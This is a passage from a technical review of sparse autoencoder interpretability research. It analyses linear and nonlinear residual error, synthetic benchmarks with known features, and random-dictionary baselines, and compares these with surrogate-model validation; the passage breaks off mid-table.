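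Under this model, a linear map can predict the residual well if the missing features and the dense part are perpendicular to the learned features. The map copies the perpendicular directions and discards the rest, leaving only the introduced error unpredicted. If that error does not depend much on width, this explains the flat nonlinear FVU. The fitted floor of 0.186 is about 0.03 above the nonlinear FVU. In the model, the dense part accounts for this gap, but an extrapolated floor is weak evidence for such a small difference.

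The model also explains why the squared length is predictable. Suppose the features are perpendicular and feature i is either absent or present at a fixed strength sᵢ. Each active feature then adds sᵢ² to the squared length, and a linear probe equal to the sum of all the feature directions, each multiplied by its sᵢ, gives the same total when applied to x. If the strengths vary, the prediction is no longer perfect. For independent strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the correlation between predicted and actual squared length is 0.90. (The paper's appendix gives 0.73 because of an arithmetic slip.) A linear probe cannot predict the squared length of Gaussian noise centred on zero, because x and −x have the same length and are equally likely.

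But a residual without sparse features can also pass the test, because the regression uses all of x. Suppose the residual is pure noise that is twice as strong on computer code as on prose, and x has a direction for "code". In thousands of dimensions, the length of the noise vector hardly varies for a given strength, so the code direction predicts that length almost perfectly.

Engels and colleagues tested the vector regression on simulated activations. They used the reconstructions of a 16,000-atom SAE as the activations, so that every true feature was known, and hid some of the atoms to create missing features. They added Gaussian noise to the activations to imitate the dense part, and to the SAE's output to imitate introduced error. The regression's estimates of the dense part and the introduced error had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise added, and each estimate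 was almost unrelated to the other kind of noise.

This supports the arithmetic, but the simulation models the encoder's errors as independent noise in the output, so it assumes they can't be predicted from x, which is the point in dispute. A real encoder's errors are a function of x, and part of that function may be linear.

### Tests on each part

If linear error consists mostly of missing features and nonlinear error does not, the two should behave differently. Engels and colleagues found that the squared length of the nonlinear error was notably harder to predict from x than that of the linear error. They then took a 16,000-atom SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large and trained a new SAE on each error. After about 100 million tokens, the new SAEs had an FVU of 0.54 on the linear error and 0.59 on the nonlinear error.

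The atoms trained on the linear error were also easier to interpret. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation for each of 1,000 atoms per SAE, then used it to predict whether the atom was active on other text. It scored about 5 percentage points higher for atoms trained on the linear error.

All these differences are in the predicted direction, but they are weak evidence that the linear error contains *missing* features. The linear error is Bx plus a constant. If x is a sparse sum of features, so is Bx, with the same codes and with each feature direction multiplied by B. A new SAE can therefore find interpretable atoms in the linear error even if the original SAE already had an atom for every feature. Even if the residual were just a tenth of x, the new SAE would do as well as one trained on x. Comparing the activity of the new and original atoms would help show whether any of the features were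 new.

The FVU of 0.54 is not especially good either. The original SAE, with about the same number of atoms, left roughly 0.31 of the activations' variance unexplained. The new sparse dictionary left more than half of the linear error's variance unexplained, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the dense part may be responsible.

Adding either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction improved the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that error, with perhaps a slightly larger benefit from the linear error. The nonlinear error is therefore not harmless noise. Other dictionaries also seem able to capture some of the residual. Reconstructions from SAEs on the previous layer, and on the attention block and MLP that follow it, linearly predicted up to about 10 percent of the residual.

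### The split on clinical text

A dictionary trained on general text may have few atoms for any one subject. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 activations of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 50 million tokens of text, all of it medical questions and answers. On this kind of text, their SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at similar L0.

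They then applied the regressions of Engels and colleagues to the 9B model. The residuals of the medical SAEs had a less predictable length and a smaller linear share than those of Gemma Scope, which suggests that much of Gemma Scope's linear error on clinical text came from medical features it had not learned. This comparison is more informative than the regression alone because it shows which part of the error falls when the dictionary changes. However, the encoder changed too. The medical SAEs could also have gained by learning the format of the text, since about 183,000 of the 195,000 examples come from one set of multiple-choice exam questions.

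O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the medical SAEs leave a smaller and more purely nonlinear residual. The total residual did shrink, but its nonlinear part must have grown, because they also report a higher nonlinear FVU, which is a share of the activations' variance. For example, if the total FVU falls from 0.30 to 0.20 while the nonlinear share of the residual rises from 50 to 90 percent, the nonlinear FVU rises from 0.15 to 0.18.

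This doesn't fit well with the idea that training on a narrow subject removes linear error and leaves the rest unchanged. One possible explanation is poor training. The narrow-subject SAEs had up to a million atoms but were trained on only 49 million tokens, while Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on at least 4 billion. Too little training could leave atoms badly placed, which would add dictionary error, some of it nonlinear.

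Others have suggested using the split in circuit analysis, which traces how features in one layer affect features in later layers. The online post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* examines the residuals in a circuit that Gemma 2 2B uses to match verbs to their subjects. Removing the residuals badly damages the circuit. A commenter proposed restoring the linear and nonlinear parts separately. If only the nonlinear part helped, the residual might matter only because later layers do not work properly on an altered activation. If the linear part helped, it might contain features that are too weak, and spread over too many dimensions, for an SAE to gain much by learning them.

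Nobody in that discussion had run the experiment. There is already some evidence that the residuals carry specific information. Replacing the residual from one prompt with the residual from another pushed the model towards the verb form that the second prompt required.

### Predictability that comes for free

An R² of 30 or 50 percent is less impressive than it looks, because x contains the residual r and the baseline is therefore above zero. When everything is measured relative to its average and the activations are scaled to have variance 1, ‖r‖² averages f, the FVU. If rescaling the reconstruction x̂ cannot reduce the error, then x̂·r averages zero, so x·r, which equals x̂·r + ‖r‖², also averages f.

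Now predict the residual as f times x. The mean squared error of this prediction is

f − 2f × f + f² = f(1 − f)

The residual's variance is a fraction f of the total variance, so this crude prediction has an R² of f. The best linear map must do at least as well. If the FVU is 0.31, a linear map can therefore explain at least 31 percent of the residual's variance, whatever caused the residual.

The assumption about rescaling seems to hold for Gemma Scope. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best single rescaling factor on clinical text was close to 1 for both Gemma Scope and their own SAEs. So Gemma Scope's reconstructions show little uniform shrinkage, even though they are shorter than the activations.

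The baseline accounts for 31 of the roughly 50 percentage points of R² at 16,384 atoms, and 22 of about 29 at a million atoms. The remainder arises because the residual is concentrated in directions where the SAE explains little of the variance. If the SAE missed the same share of the variance in every direction and the residual were unrelated to the reconstruction, no linear map could beat the baseline.

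This also explains a result that Engels and colleagues attributed to unrealistic data. They simulated activations as sparse sums of 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions and hid some of the directions to imitate an SAE. The error consisted entirely of missing sparse features, so the nonlinear FVU should have been zero. Instead, as they hid more features, it followed a parabola that peaked in the middle. Random directions are spread evenly through the space, so f(1 − f) predicts this parabola, with a maximum of 0.25 when half the variance is missing.

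### From predictability to causes

One of two inferences connecting the split to the sources of error is that the linear part consists of features the SAE has not learned. This follows only if the SAE's mistakes on the features it has learned are not linear in x and the residual contains little dense structure. Engels and colleagues explicitly make the first assumption but do not make the second, because they expect some of the linear part to be dense.

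Systematically low weights violate the first assumption. If an SAE returns every feature at 90 percent strength, the residual is a tenth of x and therefore perfectly linear in x, although no feature is missing. Engels and colleagues rule out this simple case because the prediction Bx would then point in the same direction as x, with a cosine near 1, whereas they measured a cosine of around 0.5.

Uneven underestimation could still pass that check. Suppose x contains four perpendicular features at strength 1, and the SAE returns one of them at half strength and the other three correctly. The residual then has a cosine of 0.5 with x. Rescaling the whole reconstruction by the best factor, 1.08, only reduces the squared residual from 0.25 to 0.23. Yet if the SAE always halves that feature, the error is perfectly linear, and better weights would remove all of it. The gradient pursuit experiment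 is direct evidence that some linear error is inference error, because most of its small improvement came from the linear part.

Dense structure can also be linear. If an SAE leaves out a subspace perpendicular to everything else, a linear map can recover that part of the residual exactly from x, even when nothing in it is sparse. Such structure seems to exist. Sun and colleagues traced dense atoms to a subspace of the activations. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B alongside a 24-dimensional linear channel. The channel reduced the number of dense atoms by up to 84 percent. Removing what it had absorbed multiplied the model's prediction loss by 7.5, compared with 2.8 for removing the top 24 principal components.

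A standard SAE without the channel reconstructs at least some of this component using many atoms. Deng and colleagues therefore show that important dense structure exists, but not how much of it ends up in the residual.

The other inference is that the nonlinear part does not consist of sparse linear features. This assumes that a linear map can separate all the missing features from the learned ones, which is doubtful under superposition, because no linear map can read every feature correctly when there are more features than dimensions. No one-layer encoder can either, for the same reason.

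For example, take four features in a plane, along (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), with exactly one of them active at strength 1 on each activation. A dictionary has two atoms along (1, 0), one along each of (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and none along (0, −1). The residual is zero except when the missing feature is active. The best linear map from the activation explains only two thirds of the residual's variance, because a linear map that predicts zero for the other three features must also predict zero for the missing one. The remaining third counts as nonlinear error, although all of the error comes from a missing sparse feature.

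A feature with a correct atom can also produce nonlinear error if the encoder activates the atom only some of the time. Suppose a feature is present at strength 1 on 5 percent of activations and at strength 2 on another 5 percent, and a JumpReLU encoder has a threshold of 1.5. The encoder misses the feature at strength 1 but gets it right at strength 2. The error therefore rises and then falls as the feature gets stronger, and a linear fit to the feature's strength explains only 17 percent of the error's variance. The error is still one linear feature with a fixed direction, and a solver could remove all of it.

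The table adds two simple cases to these examples. In the first, a dictionary has two copies of one atom and no atom for a perpendicular feature. In the second, ten atoms cover the circle from earlier, with one active at a time.

| Cause of the residual | Source of error | Linear share |
|---|---|---|
| One feature always at half strength | inference | 100% |
| Weak cases of a feature below the threshold | inference | 17% |
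| Missing atom, perpendicular feature | dictionary | 100% |
| Missing atom, four features in a plane | dictionary | 67% |
| Dense subspace with no active atoms to spare | structural | 100% |
| Circle with ten atoms, one active | structural | 3% |

Inference, dictionary and structural error can each produce an entirely linear residual, and each can also produce nonlinear error. Splitting the residual into linear and nonlinear parts therefore cannot identify any of the three or limit how large it is. The split can rule out some specific explanations: an R² well below 100 percent means that the residual is not just the activation's component in a subspace the SAE leaves out, and an R² well above the FVU means that the SAE does not miss the same share of variance in every direction.

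As with the fitted floors, encoder mistakes, undertraining or curved structure could each keep the nonlinear FVU flat. The gradient pursuit result from Engels and colleagues counts against the encoder explanation only as far as that solver finds good codes. They take the flat FVU as a sign that making SAEs wider may not be the best way to explain more of a model's behaviour, which is still a reasonable reading for SAEs trained like Gemma Scope.

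## Experiments where the true features are known

With synthetic data, a researcher can check a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against known features. The researcher picks the feature directions, draws sparse codes and multiplies the two to get activations. Most of these tests commit the "inverse crime" to some degree, meaning that they generate data from the same model the SAE assumes, so success is weak evidence of how well the SAE works on real activations. But the tests can show which part of an SAE fails, because the researcher can replace a learned part, such as the dictionary, with the correct one.

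A crossed design does this for the dictionary and the inference method separately by testing every combination of them:

| | Trained encoder | Per-sample solver |
|---|---|---|
| SAE's dictionary | the ordinary SAE | the SAE with its encoder replaced |
| True dictionary | an encoder trained for the true atoms | the oracle |

Moving across a row changes only the inference, and moving down a column changes only the dictionary. The design needs all four cells because the two effects may not be additive. Suppose recovery is 0.3 in both cells of the top row, 0.4 for an encoder with the true dictionary and 0.95 for the oracle. Good recovery then requires both the right dictionary and better inference, but a team that tested only the top row would conclude that inference doesn't matter, and one that tested only the left column would conclude that the dictionary hardly matters.

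### Known codes, known dictionary, or neither

O'Neill and colleagues ran three versions of a small problem with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 features active at a time.

In one version of the experiment, the encoders were trained to predict the true codes, so there was no dictionary to learn. An SAE encoder still did worse than an MLP, and the widest MLP, with 1,024 hidden units, finished with an MCC about 0.1 higher. The gap must therefore come from the encoder, as one would expect from the amortisation theorem.

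Another version fixed the dictionary to the true features and trained the encoders to reconstruct the activations. The MLP scored nearly 10 percent higher than the SAE encoder. A per-sample solver that started from the SAE's codes did best, with an MCC of about 0.75. These results fill the bottom row of the crossed design. However, in the objectives as the paper states them, only the solver's has a sparsity penalty. The encoders' objective did not favor a sparse code over another that reconstructed equally well, which may explain part of their shortfall.

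When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes from 1,024 training samples, the solver's advantage disappeared. The SAE, the SAE with a per-sample solver and the MLP all reached a similar MCC for the codes. Sparse coding, which uses a solver throughout training, scored over 10 percent higher. Its dictionary and the MLP's were both about 10 percent better than the SAE's.

In the same small problem, a solver helped when it used the true dictionary but not when it used the SAE's. Scores are harder to compare between the versions because the MCC was about 0.75 at best with the dictionary known and 0.7 to 0.8 with it unknown, although knowing the dictionary should not make recovery harder. Differences in training probably contribute to this result.

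Negative weights may also lower the scores. O'Neill and colleagues drew the true weights from a normal distribution, so half of them are negative. Even a ReLU encoder that got every positive weight exactly right and returned zero for the rest would have an MCC of only 0.73. The same limit would apply to the MLP, so it doesn't explain the MLP's lead over the SAE.

The larger runs cover only the version with known codes. With 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, 20 active features and 500,000 samples, the MLP's lead over the SAE grew slightly. When some features were much more common and stronger than others, the ranking of the methods stayed the same, but the MCC in the version with nothing known fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. O'Neill and colleagues also varied the numbers of features and dimensions in the small problem. Sparse coding beat the SAE almost everywhere, most clearly where compressed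 sensing predicts that recovery is possible.

The paper's own solvers were basic. Least angle regression, an established algorithm for the penalised problem, recovered both codes and atoms better than any of the paper's other methods, so the solver results are probably too low.

### Held-out combinations of features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues made the test harder by changing which features occur together. An encoder learns from the combinations in its training data, but a solver works on each activation separately, so it should perform equally well on new combinations.

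The three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show what can go wrong. Suppose the training data contain features 1 and 2 together, or 2 and 3 together, and the task is to tell whether the strength z₁ of feature 1 exceeds 0.5. A linear classifier can do this perfectly by writing x in terms of f₁ and f₂ and checking the coefficient of f₁. Now features 1 and 3 occur together for the first time. Because the three directions add up to zero,

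x = z₁f₁ + z₃f₃ = (z₁ − z₃)f₁ − z₃f₂

The classifier therefore checks z₁ − z₃ instead of z₁. If strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, it misses three quarters of the cases where z₁ exceeds 0.5, and its accuracy drops from 100 to 62.5 percent. A solver that looks for a nonnegative code with two active features finds the correct code.

A bigger encoder does not fix this. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to an SAE encoder in a similar toy problem, it recovered the training combinations almost perfectly, but it assigned every activation from the new combination to one of the training combinations.

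Their main experiments use 50 to 10,000 features, with ten active at a time and strengths between 0 and 1. In training, feature 1 occurs only with features from one half of the list, and in the test only with features from the other half. The other features can occur in any combination when feature 1 is off, so the training data contain every feature. The experimenters compared five approaches:

- SAEs with their own encoders.
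- FISTA on the SAE's dictionary, starting from zero.
- FISTA on the SAE's dictionary, starting from the encoder's code (a warm start).
- FISTA with the true dictionary, which is the oracle.
- Dictionary learning that alternates between FISTA and updates to the atoms.

The oracle worked at every size, detecting with about 97 percent accuracy whether feature 1 was above 0.5 in the new combinations. The paper reports its MCC as at least 0.95 in the results and at least 0.83 in the conclusion. This may be because the higher figure accompanies a plot for familiar combinations, while the conclusion is about new ones. If so, the oracle's MCC also drops when the combinations change.

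Dictionary learning with FISTA did well on small problems but badly on large ones. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, its MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training samples to 0.98 with 1,000. With 10,000 features, its MCC was only about 0.3, though the method did nearly as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. More data helped SAEs much less. With 100 features, the TopK and ReLU versions levelled off at an MCC of 0.35 to 0.45, and the JumpReLU version's MCC fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

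Replacing the SAE's encoder with FISTA made little difference in the main comparison. The encoder, FISTA from zero and FISTA from a warm start all had an MCC of about 0.15 to 0.4. The two FISTA versions had to agree because the penalised problem is convex and 100 steps were enough to converge. Dictionary learning reached 0.75 to 0.95 at the sizes where it worked. Barin-Pacela and colleagues concluded that the dictionary, not the inference, is the bottleneck.

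They also measured the atoms directly. With 5,000 features, the average cosine between learned and true atoms was only about 0.2 to 0.35, for SAEs and dictionary learning alike. The atoms had the right length, so the error was in their direction. The supports were almost entirely wrong too:

| SAE | Active atoms (truth: 10) | Share of them that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 120 | 0.9% |
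| JumpReLU | about 300 | 0.5% |
| TopK | about 10 | 3% |

Random choice would get 0.2 percent right.

### Is the dictionary the bottleneck?

The first comparison put FISTA at a disadvantage because it used a penalty of 0.1, while the SAEs had trained with a penalty of 0.0001. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore repeated the test with penalties from 0.001 to 2. With 5,000 features and the best penalty, FISTA on a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the encoder. The oracle peaked at about 0.95, so better inference alone closes about a fifth of the gap between the SAE and the oracle. In an appendix, they write that replacing the encoder consistently improves on the SAE's codes, which seems to contradict the claim that it doesn't help.

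More importantly, the experiment omits one cell of the crossed design, an encoder with the true dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues tested that combination and found that the encoder did worse than the solver. Their problem had only 16 features, though, so we can't tell from it how large the shortfall would be with 5,000.

A rough calculation can estimate how well a TopK encoder would recover the support using the true atoms. The rule that gives 47 dimensions for 100 features gives about 125 for 5,000. Suppose the true atoms point in random directions and the encoder scores each atom by projecting x onto it. The ten active features then add random noise to every score, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. About five of the nearly 5,000 inactive atoms score above 0.5 by chance. About half of the active features also score above 0.5, so the encoder gets about half of the support right and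 its MCC is about 0.7.

| | Encoder | FISTA |
|---|---|---|
| SAE's dictionary | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| True dictionary | about 0.7 (calculated) | 0.95 |

On these figures, the true dictionary adds 0.45 to 0.55 to the MCC, and better inference adds 0.15 to 0.25. This supports the view that the dictionary is the larger problem at this size, but inference is a problem too. The comparison is approximate because the calculation uses a TopK encoder, whereas the 0.25 comes from ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs.

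With 100 features, by contrast, TopK's error seems to come mainly from the encoder. The dictionary's atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA on that dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations. Yet the encoder got only 49 percent of the support right, and its MCC stayed below 0.45 in the experiment on sample size. The calculation above gives about 55 percent for projection onto the true atoms at this size, so a perfect dictionary would hardly have improved the support.

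The large dictionaries may have been poor because they had too little training data. The experiments that varied the number of features used 5,000 training samples. With 5,000 features and ten active at a time, each feature appears in only about ten samples. Language model SAEs train on hundreds of millions of activations or more, so they have much more data per feature, at least for common features. The experiment that varied the amount of data used only 100 features, so it didn't test whether more data would have improved the larger dictionaries.

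The sparsity penalty on the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs was also far too weak. At small sizes they activated about 90 percent of their atoms, so training did little to favor directions that allow sparse codes. A stronger penalty might have produced better dictionaries with the same kind of encoder.

Finally, the encoder can cause errors in the dictionary, because the atoms adapt to the encoder during training. In another experiment, Barin-Pacela and colleagues took a trained TopK dictionary for 100 features and continued training it with FISTA in place of the encoder. The MCC rose from 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds of updates, while a random dictionary needed about 50 rounds to reach the same score. Better inference during training therefore improved a dictionary that was already nearly right.

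The paper's abstract on the conference website calls the failure a dictionary learning challenge, "not an amortisation problem", but the full paper changes this to "not an inference problem". The newer phrase is safer because replacing the encoder after training tests how the encoder affects the codes, but not how it affected the dictionary during training.

### The same methods on language models

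Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared dictionary learning with SAEs on real activations, where the true features are unknown. They therefore trained classifiers on each method's codes for eight text classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession or the sentiment of a review, and averaged the results over three seeds.

| Input to the classifier | Gemma 2 2B | Pythia 70M |
|---|---|---|
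| Codes from dictionary learning with FISTA | 95.79% | 92.38% |
| SAE codes | 94.63% | 92.21% |
| Raw activations | 95.62% | 92.21% |

On Gemma, with 16,384 atoms, dictionary learning beat the TopK SAE on all eight tasks and beat the raw activations on six. It led the SAE by an average of 1.16 percentage points.

The lead on Pythia was 0.17 points, or about 14 of 8,000 answers, with 1,000 test examples per task. Accuracy on raw activations varied between seeds by about as much. Barin-Pacela and colleagues call the lead small but consistent across seeds. The lead is too small to show that dictionary learning produces better features.

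Neither comparison can separate dictionary error from inference error, because dictionary learning changes both the dictionary and the inference at once. Running FISTA on the Gemma SAE's own dictionary would have been more useful. The tasks also don't test new combinations of features, since no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text.

### Matching pursuit on realistic synthetic data

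The synthetic data so far are simple, with features that are mostly independent and about equally common. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and more complex test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, about 34 of them active at a time. Some features appear in up to 40 percent of activations and others in about one in 2,000. Many belong to hierarchies, such as "dog" and "Labrador", and the features are also correlated in other ways.

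The SAEs in this test have only 4,096 atoms, fewer than the number of true features, because the same is probably true of SAEs for language models. Even the best possible dictionary therefore leaves out some features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each SAE on 200 million activations, with five seeds for each value of L0 from 15 to 45. They scored each dictionary by the average cosine between matched learned and true atoms. They scored the codes by F1, which combines the share of an atom's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences on which the atom activates.

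Matching pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but scored poorly on both atoms and codes. Matryoshka SAEs learned the best features but reconstructed the activations poorly. The best F1 score of any SAE was about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect those features.

Matching pursuit SAEs had shown the same pattern when trained on Gemma 2 2B, explaining more variance but scoring worse on sparse probing. In the synthetic experiment, all the true features were known, and the atoms did not match them. This rules out the explanation that the probing scores were poor because the solver had found real features that the probing tasks missed.

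Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536 while keeping the number of features the same. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features, and most SAEs explained less variance as the overlap grew. Matching pursuit SAEs explained more, even though their atoms and codes got worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that these SAEs overfit the overlap. The lower error came from atoms that don't correspond to features. It would also appear on new activations, so "overfit" here doesn't mean that the SAEs memorised training data.

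Like the language model experiments, this one changes both the dictionary and the solver. It shows that training with a stronger solver can produce worse atoms, but not that the same solver would give worse codes on a fixed dictionary.

### Good scores without the right features

Ordinary encoders can also reconstruct well without finding features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each SAE 3,200 atoms and an L0 of 20 to match the data.

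When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK atom with a cosine above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the features from the same kind of data, so the other three did not fail because the data lacked information. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on every activation, which leaves fewer alternative solutions. But BatchTopK is very similar to TopK, so training details may also have contributed.

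When some features were far more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. Given the frequencies in the experiment, the most common 7 to 9 percent of features account for 50 to 59 percent of all feature activity, and the most common 43 percent account for nearly 99 percent. An SAE can therefore miss most features without losing much variance, but the missing features are a problem for someone searching for a rare one.

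With equally common features, a simple calculation shows where the 67 percent could come from. Take an activation of length one and n atoms in random directions. The overlaps between the activation and the atoms are roughly normal, with a variance of 1/d. Let S be the sum of the squares of the k largest overlaps. If the code uses those k atoms, with weights proportional to their overlaps, it explains a share of about

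S / (1 + S)

of the squared length. For 3,200 atoms, 100 dimensions and k = 20, S is 1.6 and the share is 62 percent. Choosing each weight separately by least squares raises it to about 68 percent. An explained variance of 67 percent is therefore about what one would expect from atoms that have nothing to do with the features.

### Random dictionaries on real activations

Korznikov and colleagues tried the same idea on language models by comparing fully trained SAEs with SAEs that had one part fixed at random values. A frozen decoder keeps its random atoms throughout training, and a frozen encoder keeps its random scoring directions. A soft-frozen decoder can move its atoms, but each atom must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160.

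| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one atom | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test swaps atom weights between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checks whether the model changes the country but keeps the language. The soft-frozen SAE also scored close to the fully trained one on automatic explanations (0.88 compared with 0.90).

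The frozen decoder in this table draws its random atoms to match the spread of the real activations. With atoms spread evenly in all directions, the formula above predicts the explained variance well:

| Model | Atoms | Predicted | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 73,728 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | 131,072 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

These SAEs explain about as much variance as random directions can. The fully trained versions explain 0.85 of the variance on Gemma and 0.81 on Llama, so roughly half of that on Gemma and a third on Llama can be explained without learning any atoms.

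In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three seeds per setting, the tests could easily have missed smaller differences. The paper's claim that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is therefore too strong.

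The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than it sounds. An atom that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that direction. By comparison, the closest of 73,728 random atoms in 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any starting direction, but the soft-frozen SAE can learn a good deal about the features without starting that close to them. Its high scores are therefore not surprising.

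The fully frozen baselines are fairer, but each still trains the other half of the SAE. Probing uses only the codes, which a trained encoder can make informative even if the decoder's atoms are random, so the frozen encoder is the harder test for probing. Its improvement over the 0.5 expected from guessing is a little over 60 percent of the trained SAE's. Among more than 70,000 random directions, some will match a concept by chance.

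These results are evidence against the metrics more than against SAEs. A probing score of 0.72 is hard to interpret without knowing that random scoring directions reach 0.64. The comparison also weakens the case for TopK, which succeeded on the synthetic data but not on Gemma, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

An earlier result seems to conflict with this. When the Google DeepMind team ran gradient pursuit on a random dictionary, the model's predictions got much worse, whereas Korznikov and colleagues found only modest damage with their random dictionaries. The SAEs Korznikov and colleagues used had an encoder trained for the random atoms. They also had many atoms and a high L0, and by the formula, both increase how much random directions can explain.

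### How a stronger solver fits overlap

The same formula helps explain the matching pursuit result. In *SynthSAEBench*, three quarters of the features have no atom of their own. Relative to the dictionary, their combined contribution to an activation is much like random noise, and any atom that overlaps with it can remove some of it. When 25 of 4,096 random atoms are active, they can remove about 21 percent of such noise in 768 dimensions and 44 percent in 256.

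A one-pass encoder can't easily achieve this gain. It would have to shrink the weights of these atoms by a factor of 1/(1 + S) to allow for their overlap, but this would tend to shrink the weights of correctly active atoms too. Without the shrinkage, the same 25 atoms remove only about a fifth of the noise in either case, because they add errors in other directions. Matching pursuit avoids this problem, since it sets each weight from the remaining residual. This may be why its explained variance rises with overlap while that of other SAEs falls.

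Someone reading the sparse code would take each atom that removes noise as a sign that its feature is present. But if the dictionary is unchanged, the improvement still counts as a reduction in inference error.

In an experiment with 5,000 features and a fixed dictionary, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the support that each SAE encoder had chosen and refitted the weights by least squares. The refit made the MCC worse, even though it can never increase the squared residual. If the activations had about 125 dimensions, the ReLU encoder's 120 atoms could reconstruct almost any vector, leaving about 4 percent of its squared length unexplained. Nearly all of those atoms were wrong, so the refit reproduced the activation more precisely with the wrong features.

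A solver that halves the residual on a real SAE could be correcting the encoder's mistakes or fitting missing features with whatever atoms overlap them. The size of the improvement doesn't distinguish the two. Running the same solver on a random dictionary of the same size, at the same L0, gives an idea of how much it can gain from overlap alone.

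## Validating a decomposition as a substitute for the activation

Because wrong atoms can also produce a low residual, researchers test whether a reconstruction can replace the activation inside the network. Engineers do something similar when they replace a slow simulation with a surrogate model. A simulation of a reactor or the climate can take hours or days per run, and many analyses need a large number of runs. Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, describe the usual procedure, in which engineers fit a statistical formula to a limited set of runs, check it on held-out runs, and then use it instead of the simulator.

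The advantage of a sparse reconstruction over the activation x is that people may be able to interpret it. It saves no computation, because the network has to compute x before anyone can decompose it.

A surrogate's quality depends partly on its use. Collins and colleagues compared eight surrogates on simulated data and found that the one that predicted held-out runs most accurately was not the best at estimating the simulator's unknown inputs from an observation.

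### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a program solves its equations accurately, while validation checks whether those equations describe the world well enough for the intended use. In *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, Oberkampf and Trucano (2002) recommend doing verification first, because errors can cancel each other out and make a bad model look valid.

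The earlier example with a misdirected atom contains such a cancellation. The solver activated another atom whose feature was absent, and this error in the code offset the error in the dictionary, so the residual was zero despite both errors.

In a sparse decomposition, the assumption that each activation is a sum of at most k of n atoms plays the role of the equations in a simulation. Inference error is a matter of verification, because the best code for a fixed dictionary is mathematically defined and the encoder or solver has failed to find it. Oberkampf and Trucano recommend checking a program against exact solutions or very accurate numerical ones. For a sparse solver, these would be planted codes or the results of a slower, stronger solver. Structural error is a matter of validation, because it would remain even if every calculation were perfect.

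Dictionary error is harder to classify. It is a verification problem because it is the failure to find the dictionary that minimises a stated error. But atoms also resemble the unknown constants in a simulation, which engineers have to estimate from data. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (Smyl, 2025) divides a simulation's total error into numerical, parameter and structural error, which correspond roughly to inference, dictionary and structural error in a decomposition. Smyl warns that these parts can be confounded, so the data may determine only some combinations of them.

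A dictionary with no dictionary error can still fail validation, because the atoms that reconstruct activations best may mix several features. Such a dictionary may be adequate for compressing activations but not for identifying features.

### A term for what the model leaves out

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, introduced a model that represents structural error explicitly:

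y = M(s, θ) + δ(s) + ε

Here y is a measurement taken under conditions s, M is the simulator's output, θ is the set of unknown constants and ε is measurement noise. The discrepancy δ(s) is the difference between the true value and the simulator's output with the right constants. Kennedy and O'Hagan treat δ as an unknown smooth function and estimate it together with θ.

O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, uses an example from a 2014 study with Jenny Brynjarsdóttir to show what happens without δ. A machine turns effort into work. The simulator assumes that work is a constant times effort, and the true constant is 0.65. In reality, friction reduces the work to 0.65s/(1 + 0.05s) at effort s. Fitting a straight line through the origin gives these estimates of the constant:

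| Range of effort | Estimate from 91 measurements | Standard deviation | Estimate from unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
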